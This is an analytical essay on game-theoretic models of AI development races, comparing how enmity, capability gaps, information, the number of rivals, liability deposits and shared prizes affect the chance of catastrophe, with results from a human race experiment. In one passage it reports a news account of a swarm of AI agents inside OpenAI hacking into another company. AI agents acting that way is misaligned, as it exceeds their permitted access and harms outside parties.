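The teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that level, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

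- **What it gains.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning gives it *s* on average, and a rival's win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more. The expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- **What it loses.** If it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

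With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the probability of disaster is 50%. Raising µ to 2 lowers that probability to 0%, while keeping µ at 1 and having five teams raises it to 80%. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains from a small cut in precautions, but it makes the team less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, so the team has less to lose from the cut.

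Enmity has a large effect too. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, with µ still at 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 0% for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five.

The result is a race to the bottom. With two teams, and with µ and enmity both equal to 1, each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

### When developers know where they stand

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A more capable team can take more precautions and still compete. Balancing the gain and the loss again gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is how fast the safety level rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/*k*, capped at 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

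For two teams with an enmity of 1, *k* is 2, so each team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of µ. If µ is 1, the winner's safety level therefore averages one-third, and the probability of disaster is 67%. If µ is 2, the winner's safety level averages two-thirds, and the probability is 33%. In general, the probability of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above *k*.

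When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second best, ∆. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own at least ∆ lower, so its payoff would be at most *s* − ∆. If it stays second, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is no higher than ∆/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

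At an enmity of 1, the leader has time for precautions that take as long as its lead, and at 0.5 it has time for ones that take twice as long.

The average lead between two teams is a third of µ. With µ and enmity both at 1, the leader's average safety level is 33% and the probability of disaster is 67%. If enmity stays at 1, raising µ to 2 doubles the average lead. But some leads are then larger than the leader needs for full safety, so the average safety level rises only to 58% and the probability of disaster falls to 42%. For *n* teams with enmity *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above *e*.

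Together, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

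Ignorance is never the most dangerous case in this model. It helps to look at particular pairs of teams, here with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows any | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.7 | 0% | 5% | 80% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0% | 75% | 60% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it has less reason to worry about its own carelessness than a team that knows nothing about capabilities and thinks it has an even chance of winning. The weak team cuts its precautions, which brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, and they then have to cut theirs too. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the scores are only half as spread out as the capabilities, so a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning twice as much as it would if the scores were as spread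 out as the capabilities.

When everyone's capabilities are public, a disaster only requires the top two teams to be nearly level, because even very strong teams can then end up taking few precautions. When capabilities are private, a disaster requires all the teams to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. This is why public information is so dangerous when µ is high. At low µ and low enmity, though, public information can be safer than private information, as in the fourth row of the first table.

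Frontier developers today are between the private and public cases. They can see one another's released models and benchmark scores but not the models others are still training. The top scores on Epoch AI's index were very close in 2026, and a close race is the worst situation for safety in the public case.

In this model the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also considers less decisive races, in which a small lead only makes victory somewhat more likely. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that information about rivals has two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. So whether a developer should want its rivals to know its capabilities depends on how close they are and how much a small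 lead raises the chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more of their knowledge when µ and enmity are low and keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Sharing research is different from revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the developers slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Publishing model weights after a few months is a poor substitute, because real releases come late and are incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

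### Does an extra competitor make things worse?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams never reduces the danger when no team knows any capabilities or when every team knows them all. When all capabilities are known, the average lead shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can reduce the danger if µ is high. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 2. The chance that both are below 2 is 4%, and a disaster then follows a third of the time, so the overall probability of disaster is 1.3%. With five teams, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 5, but the chance that all five are below 5 is only 3.1%. A disaster then follows one time in six, so the overall probability is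 0.5%.

By the same formula, five teams are safer than two once µ is above about 7.3, or about 3.8 if enmity is 0.5. But adding more teams eventually makes disaster more likely. At µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, four teams are about as safe as five, and with ten teams the probability of disaster is 9%.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a more general result in favour of extra competitors by dropping the assumption that there is a single winner and only its safety level matters. In his model, every developer has a competing product, and the least restricted product determines the danger for everyone. Loosening restrictions makes a product stronger, but beyond a point that nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe.

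A developer that is stricter than its rivals then loses business without making anyone safer. So all the developers end up equally strict, and how strict they can be depends only on the developer that values winning most. If a small advantage is decisive enough, they all drop every restriction, even if the prize is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would do.

Polborn gives an example in which the prize is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. If strength has a moderate effect on who wins (an exponent of 3 in his formula), the probability of catastrophe is about 7% with two competitors and 5% with five. If the exponent is 30, it is 42% with two. (His formula gives 32% with five, but it only rules out small changes. A developer would still gain by loosening its restrictions by 5%, and the level at which no change pays carries a risk of about 38%.)

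The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about when carelessness does harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, a team's cut in safety only matters if the team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. In Polborn's model, loosening the restrictions adds to the danger whoever wins, and extra competitors mainly make it less likely that a small advantage will decide the contest. A developer comparing the two should ask whether its AI model could do serious harm even if it came third. An AI model that helps criminals probably could, but a race to a single decisive system would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

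A newer model, also co-written by Polborn, suggests the opposite. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As in the RAND model, a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it races. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on safety.

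Gan also finds that adding developers makes each one race harder, as long as the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed danger, each may slow down a little, but in his examples the total danger still rises.

On balance, these models support the common view that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but not strongly enough to justify every merger. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

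### When safety costs less speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution slows a team down. Some real precautions do slow developers down, such as a long test before release, but customers will pay for others.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, builds on the idea of a *safety tax*, which is what a developer gives up by deploying an AI system that shares human values instead of an otherwise equivalent one that doesn't. If safety takes little away from performance, developers keep safety high even when their capabilities are similar. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager consider it more likely that safety takes a lot away. In that case, a subsidy that helps a weaker developer catch up can lead both developers to cut corners on safety. Making computing power more expensive can improve safety if developers respond by giving up more performance than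 safety.

Gan treats safety work and speed as separate choices. In his main scenario, three developers race at full speed and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 54%. A shared limit on capability research would reduce the chance to 4%, mostly because safety researchers would have longer to work before the most dangerous systems arrived. These figures depend heavily on his assumptions, but they show that a developer can devote a large share of its computing power to safety and still move too fast for that work to help much.

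### When developers can wait

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, and then the race is over. Real developers can postpone a release and learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about rival states, includes this option in its model. In each round, both sides may learn more about a technology, and each decides whether to wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster.

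One result is that making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one side is ahead. If deploying the strongest version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both sides wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the strongest version they have at every stage. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous. Once both sides are deploying their strongest versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

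Something similar happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model if an AI built with no precautions causes a disaster only 10% of the time, rather than always, as they assume. Each cut in safety then adds a tenth as much risk of disaster, while the gain from winning is about the same. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the teams take every precaution only if µ is at least 20, instead of 2. At µ = 2 they take none, and the probability of disaster is 10% instead of 0%.

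In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, a bigger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one, but this may not hold when developers can wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable laggard with high enmity may use it while still behind, because it has little chance of winning safely, and it would be more careful if it caught up. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards, as it found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

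A leader therefore can't assume that extending its lead will make the whole industry safer. If its closest rival is desperate and has an AI system good enough to deploy, a longer lead may make the rival more reckless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, higher enmity never reduces the danger.

If the same rivals keep meeting, they can also reward each other for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement, because each side would lose future benefits by breaking it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also models a race over many rounds, with players choosing in each round whether to follow safety precautions.

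### Adding a regulator

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. In the earlier case of five teams with µ and enmity both at 1, where nobody knows any capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. If a regulator required at least 0.9, every team would choose exactly 0.9, and the probability of disaster would fall from 80% to 10%. Each team would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.18.

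So a team that cares only about its own payoff would welcome the rule. But this holds only if the rule covers all five teams and the regulator can measure safety levels, which is much harder for a real AI model than for a variable in an equation.

If teams know their own capabilities, they don't all benefit equally from a safety rule. A weak team may have no realistic chance of winning without cutting corners, so it could reasonably oppose a rule that its stronger rivals support.

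### What a developer can use

These models can help a developer work out where the pressure on its safety work is coming from.

| What to estimate | Effect of a higher value on safety | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of capability compared with cutting corners (µ) | Raises it | How far apart rivals usually finish, compared with the time that precautions take |
| Enmity | Lowers it | How bad each developer thinks a rival's safe success would be |
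| Number of serious rivals | Usually lowers it | How many could plausibly finish first, or cause a disaster without finishing first |
| The leader's lead | Usually raises it, unless a capable laggard gambles | Months between comparable models |
| Decisiveness of a small lead | Usually lowers it | How many customers or contracts go to whoever is slightly ahead |
| Cost of safety in performance | Lowers it | Performance with and without each safeguard |

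The percentages are not forecasts. In the simplest case, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 0% as µ rises from 1 to 2, and nobody can measure µ for real developers nearly that precisely. The older model also assumes how much a given precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

More detailed models have the same problem. Gan takes his 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calls it illustrative. He also assumes how fast racing developers go and sets the strength of the contest between them so that they choose that speed. His finding that the contest explains most of their haste therefore depends on this assumption. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the extra danger from racing, down from 65%.

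The directions of these effects are more useful, particularly for deciding what to change. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its only close rival, and its full set of precautions would take six months. If everyone's capabilities are public and enmity is 1, it can take a third of those precautions without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake. It could take two-thirds if it doubled its lead or if enmity fell to 0.5.

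This calculation depends on the rival's enmity, not the developer's, because the rival decides whether to overtake. The developer can't lower that enmity just by worrying less about losing. It would have to convince the rival that the developer's success would be acceptable, for example by offering the rival a share of the benefits.

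## Testing whether a larger shared danger makes rivals stop

Two recent models reach different conclusions about whether a worse shared disaster would make rivals more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), finds that if losing control of superintelligence would be costly enough, each country's best response is to pause, whatever its rival does. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the cost of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy, so as that cost grows, they deploy at an expected loss in a wider range of situations.

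### How a high enough cost can stop a country

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A country that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win. The result depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap, ∆.** This is how far ahead the leader is, with 0 meaning that the rivals are equal.
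- **The winner's advantage, W.** At 0, coming second is as good as winning safely. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C.** The unit is the value of a safe win. If W is 1 and C is 2, disaster is worse than losing by twice as much as winning is better than losing.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ.** The paper describes this as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, though, somebody always wins, and σ only sets how much luck matters.

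If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of disaster, and if it paused, there is none. The loser's precautions make no difference.

When two rivals are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a country that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

| | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **A races, B pauses** | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
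| **Both race** | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of winning safely by 19.5 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. Racing is worth it only if C is below about 1.6.

If B races, pausing lowers A's chance of winning safely by 24.3 points and lowers the chance of disaster by only 2.74 points. Pausing is then worth it for A only if C is above about 8.9.

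When C is below 1.6, both countries race (the paper calls this Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria. Above 8.9, both pause (Safe Harmony).

The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice (a ∆ of 0.2). If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses. The laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

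The thresholds for equal rivals change a lot with the other quantities:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The choice between racing and pausing also depends heavily on how bad an actor thinks losing would be. Under this model, an actor who considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction, as Katzke and Futerman assume, has a C of 0 and should race. If the actor instead thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is ten times the gap between victory and defeat, it should pause in every row except the first.

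### Why the cost can cancel out

Tan models *preemption*, which means acting earlier than one would like because a rival might act first. Each of two players can deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π, the AGI works safely and is worth *V*. The second player to deploy gets a share *S* of that value, and the first gets the rest. If the AGI fails, both suffer damage *D*. Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero, so the first player gets nearly all the value.

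As an invented example, let *V* be 100, π be 60%, *I* be 10, *S* be 0 and *D* be 200. The player that deploys first expects 60 from success, minus 80 in damage and 10 in costs, for a total of −30. The other player gets no prize but suffers the same expected damage, so it expects −80. Deploying first is better by 50, even though its expected payoff is negative.

If *D* rises to 2,000, going first is worth −750 and going second −800, so the difference is still 50. The expected damage is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

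Going first beats going second if (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, which here means that *V* is above 16.7. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 150. Between these values, a player deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". With *D* at 2,000, it runs from 16.7 to 1,350.

Greater danger doesn't make players keener to deploy, as long as they consider each other equally safe. The point at which they prefer to go first stays the same, and more of the deployments above that point have a negative expected payoff.

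The damage no longer cancels out if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 60% and the rival's at 50%, going first is better by 70 when *D* is 200 and by 250 when *D* is 2,000. A developer that worries a lot about catastrophe and distrusts its rivals therefore has the strongest reason to hurry.

The same formula applies when a player thinks its rival is safer, though Tan doesn't discuss this case. If the player thinks the rival is 10 points safer, it should let the rival go first once *D* is above 500. Few developers seem to consider their competitors safer than themselves.

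### Does holding back alone reduce the danger?

The two papers reach different results mainly because they assume different things about what happens when only one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of failure. The total danger stays the same, so its size can't be a reason to wait. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back against a racing rival lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to 12.3%. If disaster is bad enough, even that small reduction outweighs the lost chance of winning.

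The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues falls between the two. In it, the shared danger cancels out of one side's choice if its rival accelerates, as it does for Tan, but not if the rival holds back.

The reduction in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from an odd assumption that a pausing country still beats a racing one 18% of the time, and that its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. That describes a careful competitor better than a moratorium. If pausing meant stopping entirely, the racing country would always win and the chance of disaster would stay at 15%. The two models would then agree that no value of *C* makes it best for a country to stop alone.

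Both models also assume that only one system can cause the disaster. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation because a country that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence later. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that if a loser's unsafe AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be best whatever the rival does.

Suppose, then, that each racing country's system has its own 15% chance of causing disaster, whoever wins. Two racers together create a risk of about 28%, compared with 15% for one. With equal rivals, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds become:

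| Which systems can cause disaster | What pausing means | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | Going slower, as published | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the winner's | Stopping completely | 2.3 | No value is high enough |
| Every racer's | Going slower | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Every racer's | Stopping completely | 2.3 | 2.8 |

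(When both countries stop completely, each gets 0.5 here, the same as its average payoff from a mutual pause in the published model.)

As in the comparison with Polborn's model, which rows of the table apply depends on whether an AI system can do serious harm without its developer winning the race. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company that summer. The agents could do that whether or not OpenAI was winning the race.

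Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that some catastrophes, such as those caused by misuse, could happen at very different stages of AI development. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risks to his games between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

### What happens if both sides wait

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each player. In the example with *V* at 100 and *D* at 200, a player that deploys gets −30. The players then face a trust dilemma, because each does better by waiting if it is sure its rival will wait too, but prefers to go first if it expects the rival to deploy.

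The suicide region is therefore also the range in which mutual waiting can be stable. At a *V* of 200, a player facing damage of 200 would deploy even if its rival were certain to wait, because it would expect to gain 30. If the damage were 2,000, it would expect to lose 690, so it would wait as long as its rival did. In Tan's model, a larger danger does help rivals stop once each can be confident that the other is waiting.

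Tan more or less accepts this. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes one already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He also expects that if monitoring reliably showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader would go back to weighing the catastrophe.

But the players may not keep waiting. In Tan's model, π rises as safety research continues, so deployment eventually becomes worthwhile. Each player can foresee that its rival will deploy at that point, which gives it a reason to deploy slightly earlier. Better monitoring could make this worse as that point nears, because a player that is behind and sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

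Abraham and colleagues' model shows the same problem when it is played over many rounds, with restraint easiest to maintain while AGI still looks distant. In each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and if it doesn't, countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose that, as in their earlier game, expected damage is 10 and accelerating alone brings a net gain of 8, and that each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 8 more.

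### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% chance of disaster mainly on a survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of the researchers surveyed put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Roussel and colleagues also cite an older survey with a combined 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They don't explain how they got from these figures to 15%.

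The number is at least close to the mean answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the general question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

A newer round of the same survey, with answers from December 2024, had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, adds that only about 10% of the invited researchers replied and that people at frontier companies were probably underrepresented.

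The bigger problem is that nobody asked the researchers what would happen if two countries raced to superintelligence. Their answers cover all future AI, with or without a race, so they don't provide the difference in risk between racing and pausing that the model needs.

Assuming that pausing carries no risk is also too optimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they put all 24 above 5%, even with cost-effective precautions. These estimates can't be used directly in the model, because the study counted much smaller disasters, including a loss of $100 billion, and precautions are not the same as a pause. But if pausing carried a 5% risk and everything else stayed the same, the two thresholds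 would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 and from 8.9 to about 14.

The 15% has a second job in the model, because it also sets how much speed a country gains by racing. Raising the risk to 30% therefore doubles the speed advantage as well. The two effects can be separated by keeping the speed advantage at its published level:

| Chance of disaster if the winner raced | Both thresholds for C, as published | Both thresholds for C, with the speed advantage held fixed |
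|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the published version, a more dangerous race makes it harder to justify pausing while a rival races. If the danger rises but the speed advantage of racing stays fixed, pausing becomes much easier to justify. A government would face this second case if it learned that racing was twice as dangerous as it had thought, but no faster.

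Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. *C* is how bad the disaster would be compared with losing the race, but most of this evidence concerns how likely people think a disaster is, or how worried they are. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and published two of the cited open letters.

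The government actions in their list date from 2023 and 2024, before the US Action Plan declared a race for dominance. Alarm among experts has grown since then. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But the outcome in the model depends on the views of whoever decides whether a country races, and there is much less evidence about those views.

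### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable accident, or "warning shot", would do little by itself to make rivals stop, though many people expect it would. Players might conclude that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but its size cancels out when they decide whether to stop. If each also believed it was the more careful one, the accident would make both hurry.

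Tan offers no data for this prediction. He notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, but their leaders may not have believed the warnings. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts racing in that case too.

In Tan's formulas, only the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Its probability still affects the advantage of going first, because a system that is likely to fail is also less likely to win the prize. In the example, if an accident convinced both players that the chance of success was 30% instead of 60%, that advantage would shrink from 50 to 20. Below 10%, neither player would want to go first. A warning shot could therefore slow the race directly, but in this example it would have to be extremely convincing.

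Tan also allows that an accident could make rivals stop if it were severe enough for governments to change the payoffs. In September 2026, after the hacking by OpenAI's agents, the Los Angeles Times described policymakers from Washington to Sacramento hurrying to impose new guardrails. Their response fits this exception, although the incident was far smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals. It is less clear that the model can explain why OpenAI paused some of its own training, though a short pause may not have set the company back much.

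### Changing the payoffs with liability or a shared prize

The damage cancels out because both players bear it equally, so one remedy is to make the first player bear an extra loss. Tan suggests requiring a developer to hand over a large deposit before deploying, which it would forfeit if the system was unsafe.

In the example, with a liability of 200, the value at which a player prefers to go first would rise from 16.7 to 150. Nobody would then deploy at an expected loss, not counting the liability itself. A liability of 400, twice the damage to each player, would raise this threshold to 283, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

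The calculation assumes that a player loses its deposit only if its system fails, which happens 40% of the time. But in the text, Tan says that a developer should lose the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the forfeit is certain, a deposit of 160 deters as much as a deposit of 400 that is lost 40% of the time.

Tan accepts that no deposit could match the harm of human extinction, but argues that smaller deposits still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. He also concedes that a player expecting total dominance might be willing to lose the deposit.

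The other remedy is to make coming second less bad. In the example, if the second player were guaranteed 47% of the prize, neither would deploy until *V* reached 283. The required share is close to half whenever the expected damage is large compared with the investment, so a token payment to the loser wouldn't be enough. Tan has in mind a *windfall clause*, a promise made in advance to share very large profits from AI.

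Both remedies are hard to apply to the rivals in Tan's model. If the winner gained the power to dominate everyone else, nobody could make it share the prize afterwards. A deposit avoids that problem because the developer pays first, but the United States and China would have to agree on who would hold the money. The remedies are easier to apply to companies in the same country, because a court can enforce a profit-sharing contract or seize a deposit as long as the winner is still subject to the law.

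## Predicting how rivals will react

In the models above, every actor works out its best response and then chooses it. Real companies may misjudge the danger, copy each other or panic, so a developer that wants to predict a rival also needs evidence about how people behave in races. There is little such evidence. Researchers have put strangers and language models into simplified AI races, run role-play exercises with people who work on AI, and studied scientists who compete to publish first. None of this evidence comes from observing frontier developers at work.

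### Strangers in a two-company race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers paired strangers online to run competing companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

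Players also earned a small number of points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe exposed a player to a private risk of a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. This risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30% risk. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback, so a loser kept its small earnings no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

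To see what these rules reward, suppose each player either always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. On average, they would earn:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10% the game is a deadlock, because Unsafe is better whatever the other player does and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90% it is a trust dilemma. By the earlier threshold formula, Safe is the better plan at 60% only if the opponent is at least 68% likely to choose it too. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

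Players who reasoned this way would be much more careful at 90% than at 60%. But they could also try subtler plans, such as playing Unsafe only once. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe, and it carries a risk of only 10% even at the highest maximum.

### Both main predictions failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' attitude to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't reliably predict how they raced.

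The researchers' own evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, performs poorly when it assumes that players respond strongly to payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the model and found that its main setting predicts 98% Unsafe play at 60% and 2% at 90%. The version that best fits the data assumes that payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread. A developer that predicts a rival's behavior from payoffs alone could also overestimate their influence.

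The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the 60% group in a simple comparison. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as level of risk. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambles.

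### What the exploratory analysis found

The experiment's best-known results come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for other patterns after their main predictions had failed. Patterns found this way are sometimes due to chance, so these results need a new experiment to confirm them.

The researchers examined 2,888 decisions by 338 people, leaving out the first round. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

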